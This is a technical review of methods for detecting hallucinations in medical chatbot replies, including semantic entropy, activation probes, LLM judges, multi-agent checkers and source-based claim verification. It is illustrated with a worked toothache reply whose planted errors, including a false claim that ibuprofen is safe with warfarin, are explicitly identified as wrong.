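Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of questions, including BioASQ. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning and 0.698 for a method that has the model rate its own answer as true or false. Semantic entropy is meant to detect only confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. In their medical example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. They do not expect semantic entropy to catch errors that a model learned from its training data and repeats every time.

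A long reply needs more steps, because two samples can mention different facts without disagreeing. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, and the researchers calculated the entropy across those answers and the original claim. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

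### Semantic entropy on medical questions

The main medical test uses membership exams of the UK's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. In *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health using semantic entropy*, Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues put 1,670 short-answer questions to GPT-4o ten times each. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for perplexity. The questions came from a private collection, so GPT-4o is unlikely to have seen them in training.

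When specialists marked the answers to 105 of the questions, the AUROC for semantic entropy rose to 0.97. However, the grouping fully succeeded for only 30% of the questions. An earlier version of the study, *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women’s Health using Semantic Entropy* (2025), breaks down the specialists' marks by number of groups. Its percentages imply that they judged the most common meaning correct for only 22 questions, 19 of them among the 21 where all ten answers fell into one group. Yet they accepted the most probable answer for only 57% of those 21 questions, although it belonged to the same group. Either the software grouped together answers with different meanings, or the specialists marked inconsistently. The earlier figure of 0.76 is therefore safer to rely on than 0.97.

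Two of those 21 unanimous answers were wrong, so unanimity does not rule out an error, even in this favorable test. The sample is too small to give a reliable error rate.

The AUROC was also higher for short answers, at 0.88 for those under 15 characters and 0.73 for those over 60, although there were few very short answers and the difference could be due to chance. S2 alone is about 40 characters, and a full reply to a patient is many times longer. Lowering the temperature, which makes the answers more alike, reduced the overall AUROC from 0.76 to 0.71.

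Semantic entropy did much worse on questions about medical images. *Deterministic Hallucination Detection in Medical VQA via Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain* (Asadi, Nedaee and colleagues, 2026) tested four medical models on three sets of such questions, and semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.57. The paper's own method, which reached 0.68, needs one answer and two further calculations, one with the image and one without. It measures how much the model's confidence varies from token to token and how much the image changes the probabilities. The variation in confidence alone gave 0.67, so in this test token probabilities detected hallucinations better than semantic entropy did with ten sampled answers.

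### Probes that read activations

As a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to calculate the probability of the next token. A probe is a small classifier that detects signs of error in these numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Running it adds almost no computation to a reply.

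Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates, citations and similar details as the model writes them. They had models write long, detailed answers, then used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to label each detail as supported or not. The probes learned to predict those labels from the model's activations. A stronger version also trains LoRA adapters, small additions to the model itself, which can change what the model writes unless training penalizes such changes.

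None of the training questions came from HealthBench, so its medical conversations are a fair test of whether the probes work on new material. For Llama-3.3-70B, the results were:

| Method | AUROC | Invented details caught when 10% of sound ones are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.64 | 24% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.60 | 26% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with adapters | 0.91 | 71% |

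This is the best health result for any of these methods, and it comes from long replies rather than exam answers. But with a false alarm rate of 10%, a reply with twenty correct names and dates would get two false flags on average. Obeso and colleagues consider the probes too unreliable for use in practice. In their test on general questions, stopping the model whenever a probe raised an alarm meaningfully reduced hallucinations only when it also eliminated about half the correct answers.

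The labels contain errors too. When the researchers planted 904 errors in text from Wikipedia, the labeling process found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. A probe trained and scored on these labels could be somewhat better or worse than its AUROC indicates.

The invented guideline body in S3 of the toothache reply is the kind of error these probes are designed to detect. S2 is harder to detect because ibuprofen and warfarin both exist and only the claimed relation between them is false. Obeso and colleagues list such errors as a limitation, along with contradictions of supplied text, such as S1. The probes also detected wrong answers to math problems, which contain no invented names, so they may pick up a more general sign of error, but nobody has shown that this extends to drug interactions.

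### Errors that come out the same every time

Some models repeat the same mistake often enough to matter. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) sampled ten answers per question from Llama-3-8B on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. For about 12% of the hallucinations, all ten answers were identical. A model can repeat an error because its training data contained it, or because later training has stopped its answers from varying even when the model lacks the fact.

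Li and colleagues tried to restore the variation by training models on several wordings of each correct answer. At a cutoff that let 80% of correct answers through, the share of hallucinations that semantic entropy missed fell from 33.7% to 19.0% on NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches, and from 30.3% to 22.4% on SQuAD.

The training lowered Llama's share of correct answers on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from 69% to 61%. It makes little sense to give patients more wrong answers in order to detect more of them. A second method, which trains the model to prefer varied sets of answers to repetitive ones, kept accuracy at about 69% and still improved detection. Ordinary training on single answers also improved detection in several cases, so variety was probably not the only cause.

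Another approach is to reword the question. In *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote three versions of each question, sampled eight answers to each version and grouped the answers with a more careful method. On TriviaQA with Qwen3-14B, the AUROC rose from 0.817 to 0.887. Most of the improvement across their tests came from the better grouping, and rewording alone sometimes made detection worse.

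Tong and colleagues also tested questions where the model had the passage containing the answer, which is closer to a chat in which the patient has already mentioned an allergy. On these questions, ordinary semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.61 for Llama-3-8B and 0.53 for Qwen3-14B, little better than guessing. They attribute the low scores to the small number of hallucinations. That makes an AUROC less certain but does not by itself lower it, so the results are a reason to doubt that semantic entropy would catch S1.

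*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) combines semantic entropy with a probe trained to predict whether an answer is correct. In principle, the probe could flag a wrong answer that the model repeats ten times, if the model's activations differ from those it produces when it answers correctly. They may not differ if the model learned a false drug interaction the same way it learned true ones.

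### Long replies, cost and closed models

Checking a long reply claim by claim multiplies the work. If a reply contains ten claims and the detector asks two questions about each, with three answers per question, the model has to write 60 extra answers, and another model has to group them. The patient has to wait for this unless the chatbot shows the reply first and corrects it later.

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a better estimate of the entropy to get the same performance with 41% fewer sampled answers on average. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses a different shortcut, checking every claim against the same 25 alternative replies. For each claim, a small model decides whether each reply entails it, contradicts it or does neither, and the method then calculates the entropy over those three groups. But replies that leave a topic out also count as variation. If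 15 of the 25 replies called ibuprofen safe with warfarin and the other ten did not mention ibuprofen, the entropy would be 0.67 nats, although no two replies disagreed.

Health apps built on another company's model may not be able to use token probabilities, which some developers hide, or activations, which can be read only by someone who can run the model. Counting groups of answers requires neither, and Ogundoyin and colleagues could have used it in their audit of custom medical GPTs. An app could also pass the finished reply through an open model fitted with a probe. When Obeso and colleagues tried this among five open models, the AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than for a probe on the model that wrote the text. But detection was harder when the model that wrote the text was larger than the one with the probe. The largest model they tested had 70 billion parameters, so their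 results may not hold for the much larger models behind today's main chatbots.

### How scoring can flatter a detector

A detector's score depends on how the researchers decide which answers are wrong. In the main women's health test, a model marked an answer correct only if that answer and the official one entailed each other, and it used the same criterion to group the sampled answers. An extra detail can therefore cause an answer to be marked wrong and also split the groups. The detector is then counted as detecting an error when the answers differ only in detail. This did not obviously inflate the result, since the AUROC was higher with specialists' marks, but those marks had other problems.

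Researchers can also test a detector on the data they used to set it up. Villani and colleagues calculated both their reference values and their AUROCs from the same 500 answers for each model and question set. This matters less for their main version, which doesn't use the labels, but a test on new answers would be more convincing. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* sets aside 15% of its questions for testing.

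Villani and colleagues compared their method with a simple baseline that uses only the length of the answer. They credit this baseline to *The Illusion of Progress*, a 2025 re-evaluation of hallucination detectors by Janiak and colleagues. Their own method beat the baseline in 85% of the experiments, but by only 0.085 in AUROC. A detector that measures little more than answer length would be of no use in a chat where most replies are long.

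Even an accurate AUROC can make a detector look too good, because it does not show how many warnings would be false in use. Before the extra training by Li and colleagues, semantic entropy caught 66% of the hallucinations on NQ-Open while wrongly flagging 20% of the correct answers. Suppose it did equally well in a medical chat where 50 of every 1,000 replies contained a hallucination. It would catch 33 of them, miss 17, and flag 190 correct replies. About six of every seven warnings would be false, which would give patients reason to ignore them.

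## Can another language model find the errors?

Repeated sampling cannot expose a false answer that a model gives every time. A second model might, because developers can give it the finished reply and ask whether it is true. Researchers call a language model used this way an LLM judge. Checking a reply can be easier than writing one. For example, a chatbot that calls ibuprofen safe with warfarin in a long reply about toothache may still answer correctly when asked only whether the two drugs are safe to take together.

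### What a judge receives and returns

Agarwal and colleagues used the simplest kind of judge, a general model with a prompt. The model received a health question, an answer and definitions of three types of hallucination. It had to reply yes or no and copy out any false passages. It did not receive the correct answer, although one definition referred to it.

Developers can also fine-tune a model, usually a small one, on many examples of true and false text. In *MedHal*, Lamarche, Mehenni and colleagues (2025) trained detectors that receive a single statement, sometimes with a passage such as a clinical note, and return a verdict with a short explanation.

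A third option is to divide the checking among several models. In DAS, the system built by Pan and colleagues, GPT-4o coordinates seven checkers that run on OpenAI's o3. The coordinator combines their findings into one verdict and keeps each checker's reasons.

| Set-up | What it receives | What it should return for the toothache reply |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | The conversation and the whole reply | "Yes", with S1, S2 and S3 copied out |
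| Fine-tuned detector | One statement at a time, with the conversation as context | "Not factual" for S1, S2 and S3, each with a reason |
| Several checkers | The conversation and the whole reply | S1 from the context checker, S2 from the fact checker, S3 from the citation checker, and one overall verdict |

No judge could catch S1 from the woman's last message alone, because she mentioned her allergy earlier in the conversation. The judges in Agarwal and colleagues' test saw only a single question and answer, so their scores are weak evidence of how well judges catch errors that depend on earlier messages.

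### How prompted judges compare with people

Agarwal and colleagues' benchmark, MedHalu, draws its questions from three collections. Medical experts wrote the HealthQA questions, which make up just over half of the benchmark. The rest, from LiveQA and MedicationQA, came from the public. The researchers also recruited 30 people with degrees in health or medicine and 30 without, and gave each person 50 answers to judge.

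| Macro-F1 | HealthQA | LiveQA | MedicationQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Laypeople | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4 with experts' reasoning | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

Overall, experts scored 0.70, laypeople 0.57 and GPT-4 0.56. All three did worst on LiveQA, which has longer questions that people submitted about their own situations.

The HealthQA figures imply that GPT-4 flagged about 47% of the answers that contained a hallucination and 13% of the rest. Laypeople did better on both counts, with about 59% and 9%. About three quarters of the HealthQA answers contain a hallucination, so GPT-4 would have been more accurate if it had flagged every answer. It was best at finding answers that contradict themselves, which takes no medical knowledge.

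Agarwal and colleagues then asked the experts to explain their verdicts and added the explanations to the judge's prompt. This raised GPT-4's macro-F1 by an average of 6.3 points. But the experts had already judged the answers, so their explanations probably revealed much of the verdict. The published figures imply that, with the explanations, GPT-4 flagged almost every hallucinated answer in HealthQA but also about three quarters of the good ones. The other two collections show no such jump in flagged answers. The method also has little practical use, because a chatbot with an expert available to explain the errors in each reply would hardly need a judge.

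### Errors close to the truth

Pandit and colleagues gave language models acting as judges a research question from MedHallu with either its true or its false answer. GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.737 overall, 0.844 on the easy errors and 0.625 on the hard ones. If half the answers shown to the judges were false, as the design suggests, a detector that flagged every answer would score 0.67. GPT-4o scored lower than that on the hard errors, and all the other models scored lower than that overall.

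To find out what makes an error hard to detect, the researchers generated 50 false answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. The judges tended to catch all the answers in a group or miss them all, so they were responding mostly to content rather than wording. The groups they missed were slightly closer in meaning to the true answer than the groups they caught (an average similarity of 0.715 compared with 0.696). Incomplete answers were the hardest to detect. One small model detected 54% of them, compared with 77% of the answers with fabricated evidence.

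Judges did much better when they also received the passage that the true answer came from. GPT-4o's F1 rose to 0.877, and the smaller GPT-4o mini's rose from 0.607 to 0.841. One medical model, OpenBioLLM-8B, got worse, however. These gains are a best case, because the researchers supplied exactly the right passage and a chatbot would have to find it.

A "not sure" option also helped, raising GPT-4o's F1 from 0.737 to 0.795, but GPT-4o then gave a verdict on only 34% of the answers. In a patient-facing chat, someone would have to decide what happens to the other two thirds. The option does little for a judge that rarely uses it, such as GPT-4o mini, which gave a verdict on 98% of the answers.

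GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models now. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests, still includes MedHallu, but a higher score on it would not show that a judge can say exactly what is wrong with a reply. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (Jang, Joshi and Yu, 2026) tested that ability in newer models, which had to mark and explain every unsupported passage in a hospital discharge summary, with the source text in front of them. GPT-5.4-mini, working alone, had an F1 score of 0.415 against the passages that medical experts had marked. This task is harder than answering yes or no, and the researchers had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so a larger model with reasoning would probably do better. None of these studies used a top model from late 2026 as the judge.

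### Training a small detector

A small fine-tuned detector is cheap enough to run on every reply, and a health app can run it on its own computers. The difficulty is finding enough labeled errors to train it on. Lamarche and colleagues made theirs from existing medical datasets, by three main methods:

- They turned exam questions into statements, using the right option for a true statement and a wrong option for a false one.
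- They swapped details, such as medications, between patients' records.
- They had Llama-3.3-70B rewrite one sentence of a summary so that it contradicted the source.

The result, MedHal, has 828,974 statements. Two doctoral students checked 400 of them and on average judged 91% of the labels correct.

The researchers fine-tuned five small models on part of this set, then tested them on the set's own test questions and on three smaller collections that people had annotated. Two of those collections contain errors that models made on their own while summarizing consultations or hospital notes. In the third, medical students wrote the errors into clinical notes. The table gives macro-F1 before and after fine-tuning.

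| Model | MedHal's own test | Consultation summaries | Hospital summaries | Errors by students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.70 → 0.90 | 0.54 → 0.52 | 0.50 → 0.63 | 0.91 → 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.76 → 0.89 | 0.62 → 0.63 | 0.65 → 0.63 | 0.95 → 0.98 |
| HallOumi-8B | 0.37 → 0.90 | 0.44 → 0.64 | 0.46 → 0.69 | 0.83 → 0.98 |
| MedLlama3-8B | 0.67 → 0.89 | 0.53 → 0.53 | 0.62 → 0.62 | 0.99 → 0.89 |
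| OpenBioLLM-8B | 0.41 → 0.67 | 0.34 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.27 | 0.79 → 0.90 |

All five models improved by at least 13 points on MedHal's own test. Only HallOumi, which its developers had already trained to verify claims, clearly improved on both collections of unprompted errors. Qwen3-8B, the newest model, barely improved on either.

Lamarche and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning lets small, older models compete with larger and newer ones. HallOumi's results support this, since it matched Llama3-70B on the consultation summaries and scored well above it on the hospital summaries. But results for the other four models show that the gain depends heavily on the starting model. The collections are also small, and most of these scores have margins of error of about 0.05 to 0.08. All three collections consist of clinical documents, not replies to patients.

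### Does it help to use several models?

Pan and colleagues tested the seven checkers in DAS on 260 replies, 131 with hallucinations and 129 without. Accuracy was 81.9%, sensitivity 83.2% and specificity about 80%. Semantic entropy had about the same specificity in the earlier calculation for a medical chat, where most of the warnings were false, so most of DAS's warnings in such a chat would be false too. The 81.9% accuracy does not show that seven checkers are better than one, because that would require comparing them with a single o3 judge on the same replies.

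The checkers in DAS each look for a different kind of error. In another common design, several copies of one model work on the same case and combine their answers. Jang and colleagues compared a single model with three such arrangements:

- Panel: three copies act as specialists, and a moderator keeps only conclusions that at least two of them support.
- Debate: three copies read one another's answers and revise their own over two rounds, and a fourth writes the final answer.
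- Hierarchy: three copies propose answers, three more rewrite them, and one writes the final answer.

The copies can correct each other's mistakes only if they make different ones. If a model has wrongly learned that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, all three specialists on a panel will probably agree on it, and the moderator will keep the claim. If one of them does warn about bleeding, the moderator's rule is to discard the warning.

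The researchers ran each arrangement with four models on three clinical tasks, which gives 36 comparisons with a single model. Working together improved task performance in 23 of them. The researchers also measured the share of hallucinated claims in the explanations that came with the answers. That share clearly fell in four comparisons, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and clearly rose in eight. In the other 24, the difference could be due to chance. An arrangement can therefore give more correct answers while the explanations that patients read with them become less reliable.

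The best arrangement raised GPT-5.4-mini's F1 for finding unsupported passages from 0.415 to 0.497, a useful gain. But detectors' explanations can be false too. When a hierarchy of Qwen3-32B models did this task, 9.6% of the claims in its explanations contradicted the source text. For Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, the figure was 36.3%.

Using a better model reduced errors far more than adding copies of the same one, and going from three agents to seven changed very little. Jang and colleagues kept the drafts from a Llama-3.2-3B hierarchy but had GPT-5.4-mini write the final answers to exam questions. The share of claims that contradicted medical references fell from 14.8% to 4.4%. GPT-5.4-mini's share was 4.2% when it worked alone, so the drafts from the six Llama models did not help reduce these errors.

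### Errors written to order

*Mycelium* (2026), a meta-study of hallucination detection, distinguishes natural errors, which models make while doing a normal task, from synthetic ones, which researchers create. It warns that a detector may perform well on synthetic errors but not on natural ones. The errors in MedHalu, MedHallu and MedHal are all synthetic.

How researchers select synthetic errors can make judges look worse than they are. Pandit and colleagues used three models, GPT-4o mini, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, to grade the difficulty of errors, and also tested them as judges. The three models' F1 scores on the hard errors were between 0.35 and 0.45, but all three had already missed these errors during grading, so low scores were almost guaranteed. GPT-4o's score of 0.625 is better evidence because GPT-4o wasn't one of the graders, although it may share weaknesses with GPT-4o mini.

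Synthetic errors can also make detectors look better than they are. MedHal's false summaries are original text except for one sentence written by Llama-3.3-70B, while its true summaries are entirely original. A detector can therefore score well by learning to recognize Llama's style, which would be useless on a chatbot's reply, where a model wrote every sentence. This could explain why fine-tuning produced much larger gains on MedHal's own test than on the other collections, though those also differ from MedHal in subject and format.

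The DAS test has a similar weakness, even though nobody trained the checkers on it. The replies with hallucinations came from a project in which people tried to make GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fail, while the good replies were near-ideal, physician-vetted answers from HealthBench. The two groups probably differ in style and completeness as well as accuracy, and a judge could tell them apart by those differences.

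Researchers can test for such shortcuts. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends comparing a detector with a naive classifier built on simple features of the dataset, similar to the answer-length baseline Villani and colleagues used. It also recommends tuning a detector on one dataset and testing it on another, as Lamarche and colleagues did.

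Training on synthetic errors sometimes works. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained a detector on errors that one model had inserted into reviews of scientific papers. The detector's performance hardly changed when other models inserted the errors, so it had not just learned one model's style. It also caught all 20 genuine errors that annotators had found in 1,161 real reviews, but its false alarm rate was 22.1%, or roughly 250 false alarms. Nobody has shown that the result holds for medical replies.

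*Med-HEAL* avoids the problem by using natural errors, which BioMistral-7B made when answering questions about hospital discharge summaries. The model answered 74% of the questions correctly when given one summary, but only 39% when given three. Errors of this kind seem to come from losing track of a long record, so researchers are unlikely to reproduce them by asking a model for a plausible wrong answer to a short question. But all the errors come from one small, older model answering questions a clinician would ask. A newer chatbot talking to a patient may make quite different mistakes.

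### When the judge has learned the same mistake

Language models learn from much of the same text. If the chatbot and the judge both wrongly learned that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, the judge will pass S2, and its approval may make the claim look more reliable than if nobody had checked it. The risk is probably greatest when both models come from the same developer. DAS, for example, used checkers running on o3 to look for hallucinations in replies from 15 models, including o3.

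A model can find some of its own errors. In *Med-HEAL*, five small models checked each of their own answers for a mistake and, if they found one, wrote a new answer using an example from a similar case. They then decided whether to keep the new version. DeepSeek-R1-8B's share of correct answers rose from 76.9% to 85.9%, and two other models made small but statistically significant gains. BioMistral-7B, which needed the most help, did not clearly improve. When asked for a critique, it often gave unrelated medical facts.

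Outside feedback can reduce hallucinations where self-checking cannot, but only if the model can use it. Jang and colleagues gave each model a list of the hallucinated statements that a separate judge had found in its answer. GPT-5.4-mini then cut its rate of contradicted claims from 4.2% to 2.0%, while Llama-3.2-3B did not measurably improve.

One way to reduce shared mistakes is to use a judge from a different model family. Pan and colleagues repeated their checks with Claude models in place of GPT models. The two families agreed closely when marking replies against a rubric (kappa 0.844), but on hallucinations the Claude version agreed with physicians much less than the GPT version did. Switching families therefore changes which errors a judge misses, but it may not reduce their number. Even when two families agree, both could be wrong, since they may have learned the same mistake from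 the same websites.

A rubric written by physicians also helps, because the judge needs no medical knowledge to check whether a reply meets a stated criterion, such as "warns against taking ibuprofen with warfarin". According to Farrow and colleagues, the HealthBench judge marks each criterion separately, and the score is the points earned divided by the total positive points available.

The wording of the criteria affects how well a judge model agrees with physicians. In OpenAI's original validation of the HealthBench judge, GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of 0.56 to 0.73 against physicians. Pan and colleagues first had two physicians remove subjective criteria and keep those with a clear pass or fail. The same judge then agreed with physicians on 189 of 197 items, or 95.9%. Accuracy and macro-F1 are different measures, but the clearer criteria probably account for part of the improvement.

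Rubrics have two limits. Physicians write them for particular conversations, so developers can use them to test a chatbot before release but not to check its reply to a new patient. A rubric also covers only the faults those physicians expected, so a reply with an invented dose can still get full marks, as in MHB.

### Checking the judge against people

People can check how far to trust a model judge by reviewing a sample of its verdicts. In *Med-HEAL*, three medical students reviewed 100 answers that GPT-4o had already marked, and GPT-4o's verdict matched the majority's on 94. The students agreed with each other much less (kappa 0.287), mostly because one was stricter than the others.

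The 94% is weaker evidence than it seems. GPT-4o had the correct answer to compare with, which no judge has in a live chat. The published counts also imply that the students found only 13 wrong answers in the sample, and that GPT-4o caught 11 of them. With so few cases, its sensitivity could plausibly be from about 55% to 98%. The sample was also supposed to contain 37 answers that GPT-4o had marked wrong, but the counts add up to 15.

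An audit should cover the judge's reasons as well as its verdicts. One question in *Med-HEAL* asked about the cause and treatment of a patient's broken thigh bone. BioMistral-7B's answer gave a fall as the cause and described the wrong operation. According to the patient's record, the cause was a medication. GPT-4o correctly marked the answer wrong, but its explanation was that the answer had probably misidentified the medication. The answer had not mentioned a medication, so the explanation would not have helped a patient understand the actual mistake.

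Both *Med-HEAL* and Pan and colleagues use audit results to correct the rates that their judges report, with a formula called the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

For the judge in the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 90%, a false alarm rate of 5% and a reported rate of 6.7%, the formula gives a true rate of (6.7 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 2%. The result is very sensitive to errors in the audit. If the judge's false alarm rate were really 6%, the corrected rate would be only 0.8%. When hallucinations are rare, an audit therefore needs many good replies to measure false alarms precisely. The formula also corrects only the overall rate and cannot identify which replies the judge got wrong.

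## How is a reply checked against medical sources?

A judge that relies on its training can repeat the chatbot's mistake if both models learned it. Comparing the reply with a trustworthy text reduces that risk, but in a live chat the detector has to find the text itself. Most systems that do this follow roughly the same steps:

1. Split the reply into claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone.
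3. Drop claims that the sources cannot check.
4. Retrieve passages that bear on each remaining claim.
5. Decide whether the passages support the claim, contradict it, or leave it unsettled.
6. Combine the verdicts into a score or a warning.

### From a reply to a list of claims

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known version of this procedure, which checks biographies against Wikipedia. It splits sentences into separate claims because a sentence can mix supported and unsupported information, and a single verdict would then be wrong about part of it. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of the sentences were mixed in this way.

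A language model usually splits the reply into claims. S1 in the toothache reply ("As she has no allergies, amoxicillin is the usual antibiotic") becomes two claims, one about the woman and one about amoxicillin. In S3, the claim is that a guideline recommends "this treatment". Searching for those words would find nothing useful, so the model has to replace that phrase with the names of the drugs.

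In *MedFact*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this procedure to build a Chinese test set. They took 1,500 questions from a medical collection, had one model answer them, and had another split the answers into claims. Content filters blocked 179 questions, and the rest yielded 7,409 claims. People checked the splitting for 100 questions and found no errors.

Two careful extractors can produce very different lists of claims. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese medical model, compares two extractors' lists with GPT-5's. An ordinary 8-billion-parameter model extracted about 9 claims per response, while a version trained on GPT-5's lists extracted about 47. The trained version recovered 73% of GPT-5's claims, but 46% of the claims it extracted were not on GPT-5's list. Any percentage calculated from extracted claims therefore depends partly on the extractor.

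Chen and colleagues then had a model drop claims that did not seem worth checking, based on popularity, public interest, impact and timeliness, and reviewed its choices by hand. Their example is an answer about gastritis with two claims: that certain drugs reduce stomach acid, and that a hot water bottle can relieve stomach pain. The pipeline keeps the claim about drugs and drops the one about the hot water bottle. Checking fewer claims saves money, but the dropped claim is the one a patient could act on at home within minutes.

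Other claims must be left out of this check because medical sources contain nothing about them. For example, no guideline records whether this woman has allergies. A detector should check that claim against the conversation instead, since marking it false for lack of evidence would also flag true statements about patients. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using the question itself as a second reference.

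### Finding the evidence

Software cuts documents into short passages so that it can search them. It can look for words that a passage shares with the claim, giving rare words more weight, usually with a method called BM25. The software can also convert the claim and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then look for passages whose numbers are similar to the claim's. A word search for "ibuprofen" could miss a warning about "anti-inflammatory painkillers", which a search by meaning should find.

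Some systems combine the two. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026) score each sentence as

R = αS + (1 − α)B

where S is its similarity in meaning, B is its BM25 score, and α sets the balance. On 166 claims about research papers, the best value of α was 0.9. With that setting, the top-ranked sentence was one that settled the claim in 56% of cases, and the top five included such a sentence in 94%. Searching by meaning alone did almost as well, at 55% and 93%. These figures are for finding the right sentence in a document already known to be the right one. Finding it in a whole library is harder.

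Vladika and colleagues split guidelines on prostate and breast cancer into overlapping passages of 512 tokens. GPT-4o wrote each answer from the seven passages closest to the question. To check the answer, the system retrieved seven new passages for each claim, which worked better than reusing the original seven. The original passages may not cover every claim. In the toothache example, a search for "painful tooth" would return passages on dental infections and perhaps none on warfarin.

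### Support, contradiction or neither

The verdict depends on whether the passages entail the claim (it must be true if they are), contradict it (it must be false if they are true), or leave it open. A small entailment model, trained on pairs of sentences, can check the claim against one passage at a time, while a language model can check it against all the passages together.

Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues compared a small language model, Qwen3-8B, with the entailment model on 2,035 claims. Qwen3-8B had a macro-F1 of 0.79 over the three possible verdicts, and the entailment model had 0.32. Much of that gap may come from how they combined the entailment model's results for the five sentences. They ignored the probability of "neither" and rescaled the probabilities of support and contradiction to add up to 1. The verdict could then be "not enough evidence" only when both were between 0.48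 and 0.52, yet that was the right verdict for half the claims. Requiring both models to agree on a verdict of support or contradiction lowered Qwen3-8B's score to 0.74.

MedFact has five labels:

| Label | What the evidence does | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Fully supports the claim | 66.4% |
| Partially supported | Supports part of it, or leaves some uncertainty | 20.7% |
| Refuted | Contradicts it | 1.0% |
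| Uncertain | Is relevant but does not settle it | 10.1% |
| Not applicable | Has nothing to do with it | 1.8% |

A model suggested each label, and two students with medical backgrounds reviewed it. The best model that Chen and colleagues tested had a macro-F1 of 0.47 over the five labels, compared with 0.77 for people. Models did worse when they reasoned step by step before answering, and Qwen3-32B fell from 0.41 to 0.32. The highest accuracy of any model was 71%, while calling every claim "supported" would have scored 64%.

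MedFact's test set has only about 15 refuted claims, so it is a poor measure of how well models catch dangerous claims. It is more useful for showing how they handle weak evidence. For example, one claim gives the normal range for AST, an enzyme measured in blood tests. The retrieved text explains what AST is but gives no range, so the correct label is "uncertain". Models chose "partially supported" because they treated a passage on the right topic as evidence for the claim.

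The same distinction affects how to read *MedProbeBench*, in which Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) had 17 AI systems write reference chapters on 50 kinds of tumor. GPT-4.1 judged whether the sources cited in each chapter backed its claims. To test the judge, three senior medical experts labeled 200 pairs of claims and sources, and the majority label counted as correct. GPT-4.1 had an F1 score of 86.4% and a kappa of 0.79, which together imply that it matched the experts on about 90% of the pairs.

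That is a good result, but the paper describes GPT-4.1's task in two different ways. The main text describes it as deciding whether the claim and the source concern the same or a closely related topic. The prompt in the appendix is much stricter, requiring evidence for the specific claim and not just overlap in topic. The experts applied the stricter standard, and the high agreement suggests that GPT-4.1 did too. Each pair already included a source, so the test covers only the verdict, not the splitting or the search.

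### The toothache reply, claim by claim

Suppose a detector can search dental guidelines and a reference on drug interactions, but cannot see the conversation. If every step works, the result is:

| From | Claim, rewritten to stand alone | What the search finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | The patient has no allergies | Nothing, since this is a fact about her | Dropped |
| S1 | Amoxicillin is the usual antibiotic for a dental infection | A guideline that lists it as a common choice | Supported |
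| S2 | Ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin | A warning about serious bleeding | Contradicted |
| S3 | The named body's guideline recommends amoxicillin and ibuprofen for toothache | Nothing from that body | Unsettled |
| S4 | A person with a painful tooth should see a dentist soon | Advice to have dental pain examined | Supported |

The detector flags S2, which the patient, or a judge with the same false belief, might miss. But it passes the claim about amoxicillin, because the patient's penicillin allergy appears only in the conversation.

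### The share of supported claims

Min and colleagues combine the verdicts on a reply into one number:

score = supported claims / all claims

A model's FActScore is the average of this number over all its replies except those in which it declined to answer. The toothache reply scores 2 out of 4, or 50%. If the detector had kept the claim about her allergies and found no support for it, the score would be 2 out of 5, or 40%.

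In the original test, human reviewers checked chatbot-written biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and Perplexity, which searched the web, 71.5%. An automated version of the check came within 2 percentage points of the human scores. These models are long out of date, but the score is still widely used.

FActScore assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, makes the same assumptions. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they roughly meet these conditions. Medical advice often does not meet them. Guidelines from two countries can disagree, and S2 matters far more than S4, although FActScore counts each as one claim.

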